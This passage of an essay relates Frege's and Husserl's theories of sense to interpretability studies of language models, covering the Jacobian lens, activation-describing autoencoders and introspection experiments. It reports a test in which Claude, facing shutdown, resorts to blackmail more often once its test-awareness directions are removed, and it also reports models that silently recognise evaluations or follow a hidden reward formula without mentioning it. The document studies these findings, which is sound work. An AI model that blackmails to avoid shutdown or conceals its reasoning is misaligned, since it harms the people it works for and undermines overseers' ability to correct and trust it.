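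As with the cup in the painting, Steele and colleagues found one set of directions in the activations that holds a colour and another that selects which colour the model reads out. The first set, which they call a slot, doesn't mark the colour as believed or real. Copying it from another text changed the answer about the real cup almost as strongly as the answer about Anna's belief. The selecting set acts at the end of the question. When they copied it from a text about someone's belief about another object, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it had, and never gave the other object's colour. When they removed these directions from OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect.

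A probe on the colour words also distinguished believed colours from real ones with perfect accuracy in the one model tested this way. So the activation at the colour word contains this information, but not in the part that holds the colour for the answer.

If a model worked as Frege thought language does, we might expect it to encode "blue" differently after "believes that". The shared slot is closer to Husserl's view that Anna's belief is about the cup and its colour in the same way as a plain statement is, and that only the attitude differs. But the experiment doesn't test opacity, because the text always calls the cup "the cup". Anna is wrong about its colour, whereas Lois doesn't know that two names belong to one man. To test opacity, researchers could add to the text that the cup is the prize in Saturday's raffle, which Anna doesn't know, and then ask the model whether Anna believes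 that the prize is blue.

A model may not need a mechanism specific to beliefs to keep beliefs apart from facts. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' success at tasks that test this ability to general mechanisms that detect when a representation differs from the world. An old photograph of the cup can also differ from the world, and a model can detect the difference without taking account of how anyone thinks of the cup.

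Questions about beliefs can also mislead experimenters, since a model may answer a different question from the one it was asked. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models said yes more often when X was true. The gap depended on the wording. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt".

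The models could evidently do the task, but in many cases they were checking whether X was true instead. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar expressions. When they told the models to check, it fell to 37%.

The same confusion could spoil a test of opacity. Suppose a model reads that Lois believes Superman can fly, and then answers yes to "Does Lois believe that Clark Kent can fly?" The model might treat the two names as interchangeable in reports of belief, but it might also be answering a different question, whether Clark Kent can fly.

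### Telling a difference in sense from a failure of recall

Pythia-12B may call Jack Back an actor because it never learned that he is David Guetta. Nishida and colleagues tested for this by asking the model whether two names referred to the same thing. It answered yes for 33% of the pairs that did and 29% of the pairs that didn't, which is barely better than guessing. Many of its inconsistent answers could therefore come from not having learned that two names share a referent. A difference in sense would be a better explanation if a model affirmed that Jack Back is David Guetta, rejected similar false claims, and still answered differently under the two names.

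Even then, poor recall might explain the result. The reversal curse shows that a model can have a fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it when asked in one direction. It might likewise affirm the identity but not use it when asked about Jack Back's job. A better test would put all the facts in the prompt, since models use information there more flexibly than information in their weights, as Coda-Forno and colleagues note. It would also include a question whose correct answer *should* change with the name.

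For example, in one story, Anna could know a man called Rook from the harbour and a man called Vale from the bank, without realising they are the same man. At the harbour, she sees that Rook has broken his arm. The model then answers three questions, under instructions to report Anna's beliefs without correcting them.

| Question | Only a record for each name | One object, no senses | One object, two senses |
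|---|---|---|---|
| Are Rook and Vale the same man? | Yes, by repeating the text | Yes | Yes |
| Has Vale broken his arm? | No, or unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Does Anna believe that Vale has broken his arm? | No | Yes | No |

Only the last column combines a single object for both names with a difference in how Anna thinks of it. A model could still produce those answers by keeping a word-for-word list of the sentences Anna would accept. So the experimenter should also ask the model whether Anna believes that the man she knows from the harbour has broken his arm. That description does not appear in the story, but it matches how Anna thinks of Rook. If the model answers yes to this question and no to the one about Vale, it is tracking more than names.

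## Whether a model's reports express what it represents

A model that keeps one record of Venus for all its names can still print something that doesn't match the record. Suppose a model's internal state presents Venus as the evening star, and the model has learned that Venus has no moon. Its output could then differ from the state in four ways.

| What the model prints | What differs from the internal state |
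|---|---|
| "l'étoile du soir" | Only the words |
| "the morning star" | The sense |
| "Mars" | The referent |
| "Venus has a moon", in a lie or in a role | The attitude |

Only "the morning star" requires Frege's distinction, because the model's state and the phrase pick out the same planet but present it differently. The French phrase is a translation and keeps the sense. "Mars" differs in both sense and referent, but we can describe the mistake without mentioning senses, since the model has named the wrong planet. A difference in sense alone is not a mistake, although it can mislead. For example, a courtier who knows the whole story and tells Oedipus only that he will marry the Queen tells him the truth but leaves out that she is his mother.

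In the last row, the state and the sentence have the same content, but the state treats it as false and the sentence presents it as true. This is a difference in what Husserl calls thetic character. Frege also separated grasping a thought from judging it to be true, which is enough to describe a plain lie but not role-play, which also involves imagining and pretending. Someone checking whether a model is honest will care most about wrong referents and misleading attitudes, so Frege's distinction helps with only a small part of the check.

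To tell which kind of mismatch has occurred, a researcher needs a description of the model's internal state that doesn't come from its output. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods for producing such a description.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads every activation as if it came from the last layer. It works poorly in earlier layers because they encode information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

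They change the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ very slightly and calculate how the final-layer activation changes at the same position and at every later one. The rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad \text{with } t' \ge t$$

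To read a new activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would make the model more likely to print, now or later, on average over many contexts. Without the averaging, the scores would also reflect how the model was using the activation in one particular prompt.

The method also gives each token its own direction, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of activations that one can build by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of an activation accounts for no more than 10% of the variance.

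Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses these directions by exchanging two of them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the answer became "6". Over 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the unstated intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers did, which is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" vector worked only because it contained some of the vector for "8".

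A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. After "France" was swapped for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

The J-space affects what a model reports more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space parts of two concepts, the substituted concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

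Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer is convinced that models have a shared space for intermediate results, but considers the lens a rough approximation to it and expects many false positives. The reviewer and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. The reviewer suspects that the directions for "France" and "Paris" are so closely related in Qwen that swapping one partly swaps the other. The evidence that a model reasons through these intermediate words is therefore better for Claude than for models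 in general.

### Writing Spanish and naming Spanish

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question and compared four tasks.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
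| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap affected only the first two.

After the swap, the model calls the language French but keeps writing in Spanish. Its report matches the state the researchers altered and conflicts with whatever guides the writing. So we can't ask whether a report matches "what the model represents" without saying which state we mean. A Fregean might suggest that the model has two unconnected senses for one language, as Lois has for one man. That would require the state that guides the writing to present Spanish as something, but that state might only make Spanish words more likely.

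The lens sometimes shows nothing even though the model is using the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks the lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of one line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to "65", but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

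The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that, on their theory, makes information in the brain available for speech and flexible reasoning. They think the language experiment fits the theory, because the swap disrupted flexible tasks but not routine ones. Similarly, some visual illusions affect what people report seeing but not how they move their hands. Dehaene and Naccache also cite earlier work by the same Anthropic group, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. They also list large differences between Claude and the brain, including Claude's lack of a body and lasting memories, but these bear more on whether Claude is conscious than on whether its reports are accurate.

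### Can a method that looks for words find anything else?

The lens finds states by their effect on later words, so it may seem unable to separate content from output. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the work, points out that a link between the lens and verbal reports is unsurprising because the method selects for it. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a token's J-lens vector is the direction in which a small push raises that token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. A sceptic could therefore argue that the lens detects only the early stages of saying a word.

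Some of the readings are hard to explain that way. Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence correctly while the lens showed "orange". A sceptic could call this a push toward "orange" that the copying task held back. An experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe is harder to explain as a push. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the country it implied or a different country. If the "France" vector were only a push toward the word, removing it should make "France" less likely in both tasks. Removing it in late layers had this effect. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. At that stage the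 model was apparently using the vector to work out which answer to avoid.

The lens can therefore separate what a state carries from what the model is currently outputting. But it describes the state as a list of single tokens, which makes senses hard to find. "Morning star" would appear as "morning" and "star", with no sign that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are combined. In Husserl's terms, the list may contain the predicates, but it lacks the determinable X to which they belong. If "Superman" and "Clark" both ranked high, we couldn't tell whether the model represented one man under two senses or two different men.

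A difference in words alone is easier to see. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answers with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens also shows the English "big" and "bigger". Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". One would expect this if the two languages shared a sense inside the model. The reviewer is more cautious, because an English word and its Chinese translation may have similar vectors, in which case changing the English vector also changes the Chinese one directly.

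Some results suggest that the lens can pick up a model's attitude toward what it represents. In the citrus experiment, "imagine" and "thoughts" appeared in the lens along with "orange". When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens just before its answer, but not when it answered as Claude. "Disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model choose between goals such as animal welfare and cheap food, then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the lens, though in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they started the answer with a factual error instead, "BUT" was much weaker, and the model nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

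These readings fit the idea that a model can output a claim while internally representing a different attitude toward it. But the lens lists attitudes and contents together, so "fictional" might mark the answer as make-believe or only name a topic that the conversation has brought up. A ranked list of words therefore can't separate what Husserl called thetic character, the attitude, from sense, the content.

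An intervention could show that "fictional" works as an attitude if it changed how the model treats a scene without changing the scene's content. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this with a test in which Claude, working as a company's assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. They removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The reviewer offers a more mundane explanation for part of this. Removing the vectors may simply have kept the model from writing that the situation was a test, and what it wrote instead may have led it to a different decision.

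### Descriptions in whole sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of tokens with a text. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a token's starting vector, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a small difference between the two vectors:

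$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h)) \big\rVert^2 \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained the copies on the summaries it wrote. The copies then scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

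The method is a partial test of Husserl's expressibility thesis. If an activation has a sense and words can express every sense, a good description should preserve that sense. The scores show that fewer than 500 tokens of text can carry much of what distinguishes one activation from another. The text's omissions don't refute the thesis, which is about senses, because an activation also contains information about things like grammar and position. But the scores don't confirm the thesis either, because they measure how well the text reproduces the activation, which is a vehicle for a sense. The text can do this by describing the passage the activation came from, and the verbalizer sometimes quotes that passage word for word.

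The two copies could also have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, and the scores fell only a little. The reconstructor must therefore rely mostly on features that survive translation, as a sense should survive it. This result supports the thesis better than the scores themselves do.

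They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description mentions rabbits before the model has begun that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed the related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

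That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The edit replaced only the word for the consequence, so it must have affected more than the likelihood of the edited word. The result is fragile, though, and doesn't seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

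The descriptions can also reveal an attitude that a model does not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses and looked for descriptions that mentioned being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the responses had at least one such description, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4%, from two conversations about designing tests. On the blackmail test, however, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own text did, so they can miss things the model goes on to state.

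### The wrong king of the right dynasty

Anyone can check a description's claims about the passage, although there is no direct way to check whether it is right about the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often right about general themes than about names or quotations. The verbalizer might, for example, describe a passage about a historical dynasty by naming a king whom the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though reconstruction improved.

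They then deleted claims one at a time and reran the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most. But deleting a false claim that was related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, so some false claims evidently help reconstruction.

This is easy to explain if the activations for two kings of one dynasty are close together. The score measures how close a description comes to the right vector. If the squared distance between the two kings' activations were 5% of the variance in activations, a description that was perfect except for naming the wrong king would score 0.95, well above any score the method has reached.

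Better reconstruction would not remove the problem. A verbalizer could always write "Mars" for Venus and "Venus" for Mars, and a reconstructor could learn to swap them back. Reconstruction could then be perfect even though every description named the wrong planet. Paraphrasing and translation would not expose the error, because both would preserve the swapped names. The initial training on ordinary summaries makes this unlikely, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to have any relation to the activation's content. If an externalist is right about the two Peanos, their activations are identical, so one description would reconstruct both equally well.

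One of the errors they report may concern the name rather than the referent. The verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". They counted this as false because the passage didn't include that source, but it is the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*. If the passage mentioned the *Annals* in English, as a similar passage in their training material does, the description referred to the right work by another name. A check for matching names can mistake a difference in Fregean sense for a factual error.

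### Asking the model about its own states

Researchers can also ask the model what it represents. "I notice a thought about bread" is a report about a thought, whereas "The bread is stale" may express a thought about bread. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting such a report as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state *as* one of its own states, and not just turn it directly into words.

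The last condition excludes answers that are correct only because steering made a word more likely. For example, a model steered toward "love" may answer "love" when asked what it is thinking about. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, since steering it toward "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

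Lindsey created a thought to inject by subtracting a model's activations on a control text from its activations on a text in capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, and in some trials added this difference to its activations. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it before the concept had affected their output enough to reveal the injection. No one could verify the further details they added, such as the thought being "overly intense".

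A statement can depend on an internal state and still be false. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that reply, the model said it had meant the word. This answer depended on the injected concept, but it was false because the researchers had inserted the word themselves.

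Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen correctly named the concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

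If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should tend to resemble it, but Lederman and Mahowald found that they don't. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it does so because the injection has made the word more likely, as in the "love" example. They also replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept's name. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

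Their controls make even the detection rates look less impressive. At one setting, Qwen with an injection answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. The injections did not generally make it answer yes to simple factual questions, so the bias is specific to unusual questions like these.

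Later studies separate detection from naming more directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) starts the model's answer with a claim that it has detected a thought, then measures how often it names the right one. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that also process images, and compares a question about injected thoughts with a request for the first word that comes to mind. Qwen3-VL-8B reported detecting 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random injections, and reported nothing when there was no injection. It named 3.3% of the concepts correctly, fewer than the 8.7% it produced when asked just for a word. Gemma-3-27B, however, named more concepts when the question was about thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald's explanation may not hold for every model.

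Gurnee and colleagues got better results by injecting J-lens vectors, whose words Claude named in most trials. When they injected the vector for "lightning", Claude printed the word only where it was reporting the thought, not earlier in its answer. We can't compare this success rate directly with the others, because a J-lens vector by definition makes its own word more likely.

More elaborate self-reports are harder to trust. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens vectors while Claude was describing its experience, its language became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude was describing a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The vivid language therefore seems to come from a general way of describing experience and does not show that the model is observing its own states.

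Readouts of a model's activations don't depend on the model's own reports, but the researchers who developed them also make limited claims for them. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. A well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does, and a plan whose main concept has no single-token name might not show up in the lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use their descriptions in future pre-release checks for a model's unstated awareness of being tested. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs at several positions in the text.

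## Where the analogy fails for representations that are not linguistic

Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines of text at about the right place, although no number appears in the J-lens. It must keep some record of how full the line is, but as far as the lens shows, that record is not a word the model is preparing to output. Frege introduced senses as the senses of expressions, so his account is little help with such a state. Husserl wanted a notion of sense that also covers acts without words, but his readers disagree about how much it has in common with linguistic sense.

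### Sense without words

Føllesdal calls the noema a generalisation of linguistic meaning, but Drummond warns that the generalisation may not be simple. In §124 of *Ideas I*, Husserl keeps *Bedeutung* for the meaning of expressions and uses *Sinn*, "sense", for every act. Seeing and imagining differ from speaking, so this broader notion of sense may apply differently to them. We therefore can't assume that a perceptual sense has all the features of a linguistic one.

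Shim (2005), in *The duality of non-conceptual content in Husserl's phenomenology of perception*, argues that part of the perceptual noema is non-conceptual, meaning that a person can have it without the concepts needed to describe it. Someone who has never learned what a battlement is doesn't see a castle as having battlements, but it is implausible that the battlements make no difference to what they see.

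The philosopher John McDowell replies to such cases that a perceiver can form a concept on the spot, such as "that shade", provided they can keep the shade in mind after looking away. Shim imagines someone who admires a car of an unusual red, decides their own car would look good in "that shade", and then looks back and is surprised by the colour. They may still be able to find the right red in a paint catalogue, so they have the concept, but seeing the car gives them something the concept leaves out. Shim also notes Smith and McIntyre's 1982 concession that their expressibility thesis does not require any humanly possible language to be rich enough to express every sense.

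Shim cites Husserl's distinction in the *Logical Investigations* between the meaning of an expression and a "fulfilling sense". Suppose a friend points behind you and says "Look at that horse!" You understand, but until you turn around you mean the horse only "emptily". Seeing it fills out that meaning. Husserl counts what seeing adds as objective content, so it can't be mere sensation, and he also distinguishes it from the horse. Shim concludes that this content belongs to the noema. He also concludes that it is non-conceptual, because Husserl contrasts it with conceptual meaning.

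Kidd (2019), in *Re-examining Husserl's Non-Conceptualism in the Logical Investigations*, reads the same book differently. A man reads in the newspaper that the cherry trees in Central Park are in bloom, and then goes to look. His experience of confirming the report combines the belief, the sight of the trees and a recognition that they are as he believed. Kidd argues that this recognition requires the belief and the perception to share a type of content, so the content of perception is conceptual even though the act of perceiving is not. Walter Hopp holds that perceptual content is non-conceptual and supports beliefs by fulfilling them, according to a review of his book *Perception and Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

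Kidd's argument shows that the belief and the perception must share something, such as the trees' being in bloom, but not that a belief could have everything the perception has. It is therefore compatible with Shim's castle example. Kidd also takes no position on Husserl's later work, which commentators disagree about just as much.

In lectures from the 1920s, Husserl described how sense develops before anyone makes a judgement. As Nikolić explains, the expectations involved in seeing a thing keep changing, and a surprise changes the sense of the whole thing. Sokolowski concludes that a fixed sense, one that can recur unchanged in different acts, first appears in judgement. Nikolić agrees about fixed senses but thinks that perception already presents a meaningful object, though its identity is not yet fixed. If Nikolić is right, a wordless state could have a sense as Husserl understood it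 and still fail tests that every Fregean sense should pass.

### Counting characters

The line count is a good state to test because its subject matter is simple and researchers have studied it in detail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, determines where to break a line. Suppose a text has lines of at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" fits, but "aluminum" doesn't. A person can see this, but the model receives only token numbers with no lengths attached. It has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

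Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Two experiments showed that the model uses this curve. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line. Removing the six dimensions damaged its line-break predictions but had little effect on its other predictions.

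The model's character count can also be wrong. In lists of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" separate the parts. Gurnee and colleagues put them into an ordinary line without changing its length, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens) that normally attend to the previous line break now attended to "@@" as well. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model's answers when they prompted it to compare the lengths of two lines. So the model's internal state seems to present the line as having a length it may not have, and in this respect the state resembles a sense.

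### When two senses are the same

In a letter to Husserl of 9 December 1906, which Grigore (2022), in *Frege on Informative Identities Between Statements*, discusses, Frege wrote that "an objective criterion is necessary for recognizing a thought as the same". He proposed that sentences $A$ and $B$ express the same thought if it is contradictory to suppose that one is true and the other false, whichever way round:

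$$A \wedge \neg B \;\vdash\; \bot \qquad\qquad \neg A \wedge B \;\vdash\; \bot$$

One must be able to derive both contradictions by logic alone, without knowing whether either sentence is true. Frege also assumed that neither sentence contains a logically self-evident part. In Grigore's example, "462 + 864 = 1326" and "2(231 + 432) = 1326" must be both true or both false, as anyone can see before doing the sums. "1820 + 672 = 2492" is also true, but a mistake in it would not affect the other two.

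The criterion seems to count too many sentences as expressing the same thought. Frege says elsewhere that "2⁴ = 4²" and "4 · 4 = 4²" express different thoughts, but he also believed that logic alone could prove both. Bentzen (2020), in *Sense, reference, and computation*, calls the criterion clearly unacceptable, because it would give the true statements "a = a" and "a = b" the same sense. That objection works where logic can prove that a is b, but logic can't prove that the evening star is the morning star. Textor (2018), in *Frege's recognition criterion for thoughts and its problems*, argues that the criterion gives wrong results without Frege's provisos, and that adding them makes it useless for Frege's purposes.

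Frege also seems to offer a psychological criterion, on which two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts one must immediately accept the other. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star could accept that the Sun illuminates the morning star but deny that it illuminates the evening star, so the two sentences express different thoughts. Sander (2016), in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit*, argues that the logical criterion in the letter was Frege's official one and that he used the psychological one only as an illustration.

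Whichever criterion is right, if $A$ has the same sense as $B$, and $B$ has the same sense as $C$, then $A$ must have the same sense as $C$. Similarity between vectors does not work like this. Researchers usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose two vectors have the same sense if their cosine is at least 0.8, and take three vectors in one plane.

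| Pair | Angle | Cosine | Same sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| $B$ and $C$ | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| $A$ and $C$ | 60° | 0.50 | No |

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a longer chain of smaller steps leads to the same contradiction. If we required a cosine of exactly 1, the smallest change in direction would produce a new sense, and hardly any sense would occur twice.

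The line count forms such a chain. Its vectors for 42 and 43 characters are very similar, as are those for 43 and 44, but the vectors for 42 and 90 are not. The curve has ripples because the model fits 150 counts into so few dimensions. As two counts move apart, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again, so a higher cosine does not always mean a closer count.

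The similarity also depends on which part of the model is using the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues compared directions for the current count with directions for the width of the lines. The highest cosine between them was about 0.25 in the residual stream, but nearly 1 after one attention head transformed them. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The first head matches each count with a slightly larger width, which lets it detect that the line is nearly full. So two vectors can match almost perfectly without having the same content.

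Two activations could instead count as having the same sense if they have exactly the same effects on every later part of the model. This relation is transitive, but two activations will almost never meet that standard. If we ignore small differences, the relation is no longer transitive, because those differences can add up along a chain of activations. Frege's psychological criterion has a similar weakness, since each step in an algebraic derivation can be immediately obvious even though the last line does not obviously follow from the first.

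Another option is to assign each activation to the nearest of several centres, as Sakata and colleagues did for named things, so that each activation belongs to exactly one group. This may work well for Venus and Mars if their activations lie far apart. But when activations lie along a smooth curve, the borders between groups depend on where the researcher puts the centres.

This failure is an objection to giving the line count a Fregean sense, but it is a weaker objection to Husserl's account, because human perception has the same feature. One red can look just like a second, and the second just like a third, while the first and third look different. If this feature ruled out a sense, seeing a colour would have no sense either. The fluid senses of Husserl's later lectures fit such cases well. *Ideas I* fits them less well, because it allows a perception and a memory to have exactly the same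 sense, and we would have no principled way to tell when two activations of this kind do.

### Picking out one thing

For Frege, the sense of a name determines at most one object. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the number of characters in a line, one of which is active between about 35 and 55 characters. This feature is more like the predicate "has about 45 characters" than a name, since many lines reach that length and it doesn't pick out any one of them. Frege thought that predicates have senses too, but he required a proper concept to have sharp boundaries. This feature becomes active gradually and overlaps with another that covers about 45 to 65 characters.

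Husserl can accept such a feature more easily, because in his account predicates are only part of a noematic sense and can be vague. But his account also requires a determinable X, which makes the predicates about one particular thing. No one has found a separate part of the character-count representation that stands for the line. The activation is about this line because the model computed it from this line's tokens. In words, it would be something like "this line has about 42 characters", and what "this" refers to depends on where the activation occurs.

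A Fregean can reply that not every sense is a description. In *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue that the senses of "this" and "that" consist in a causal link to an object. They distinguish picking something out as one persisting thing from recognising what it is. For example, people can follow one of two identical red squares moving around a screen, although no description of its colour or shape would distinguish it from the other. On their account, the visual system opens a file for each object, based mainly on its location and motion, before the person applies any concept to it.

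Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found something similar in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that also processes images. They gave it an image of six objects and a caption describing five of them, and the model had to describe the sixth. In the middle layers, the activation at the end of the caption mainly encoded the sixth object's position. In later layers, it encoded the object's colour and shape. The model thus seems to locate the object first and then retrieve its features.

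In another task, the model had to name the colour of one of four shapes. Assouel and colleagues swapped the position codes of two objects in the layers that retrieve colours. The model then gave the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair. Like the phrase "that one", a position code works the same way whatever the object's colour or shape.

But unlike a file, which follows an object, the code stands for a place. Assouel and colleagues also swapped two objects in an image and copied the output of the attention heads that compute the code from the swapped version into the model's processing of the original. This pushed the model toward the colour of whatever occupied the coded place in the original image. So the code works like a description after all, such as "the thing on the left". A still image can't show whether a model would follow an object that moved. Cui and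 colleagues corrected some of the models' mistakes about where things were in photographs by amplifying the spatial signal across the whole image, including the background. This suggests that the signal is more like a map of the scene than a tag on each object.

Even if models had something like object files, the sense of "this" would not determine its object without the context. This is a problem for both Frege and the Husserl of *Ideas I*. A single feature also has no object, but that is a problem only for someone who takes features to be the senses of names.

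### Dictionaries that disagree

Several people can look at the image inside Frege's telescope, and anyone who understands "the evening star" can grasp its sense. Features are harder to share. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a long list of directions, called a dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$
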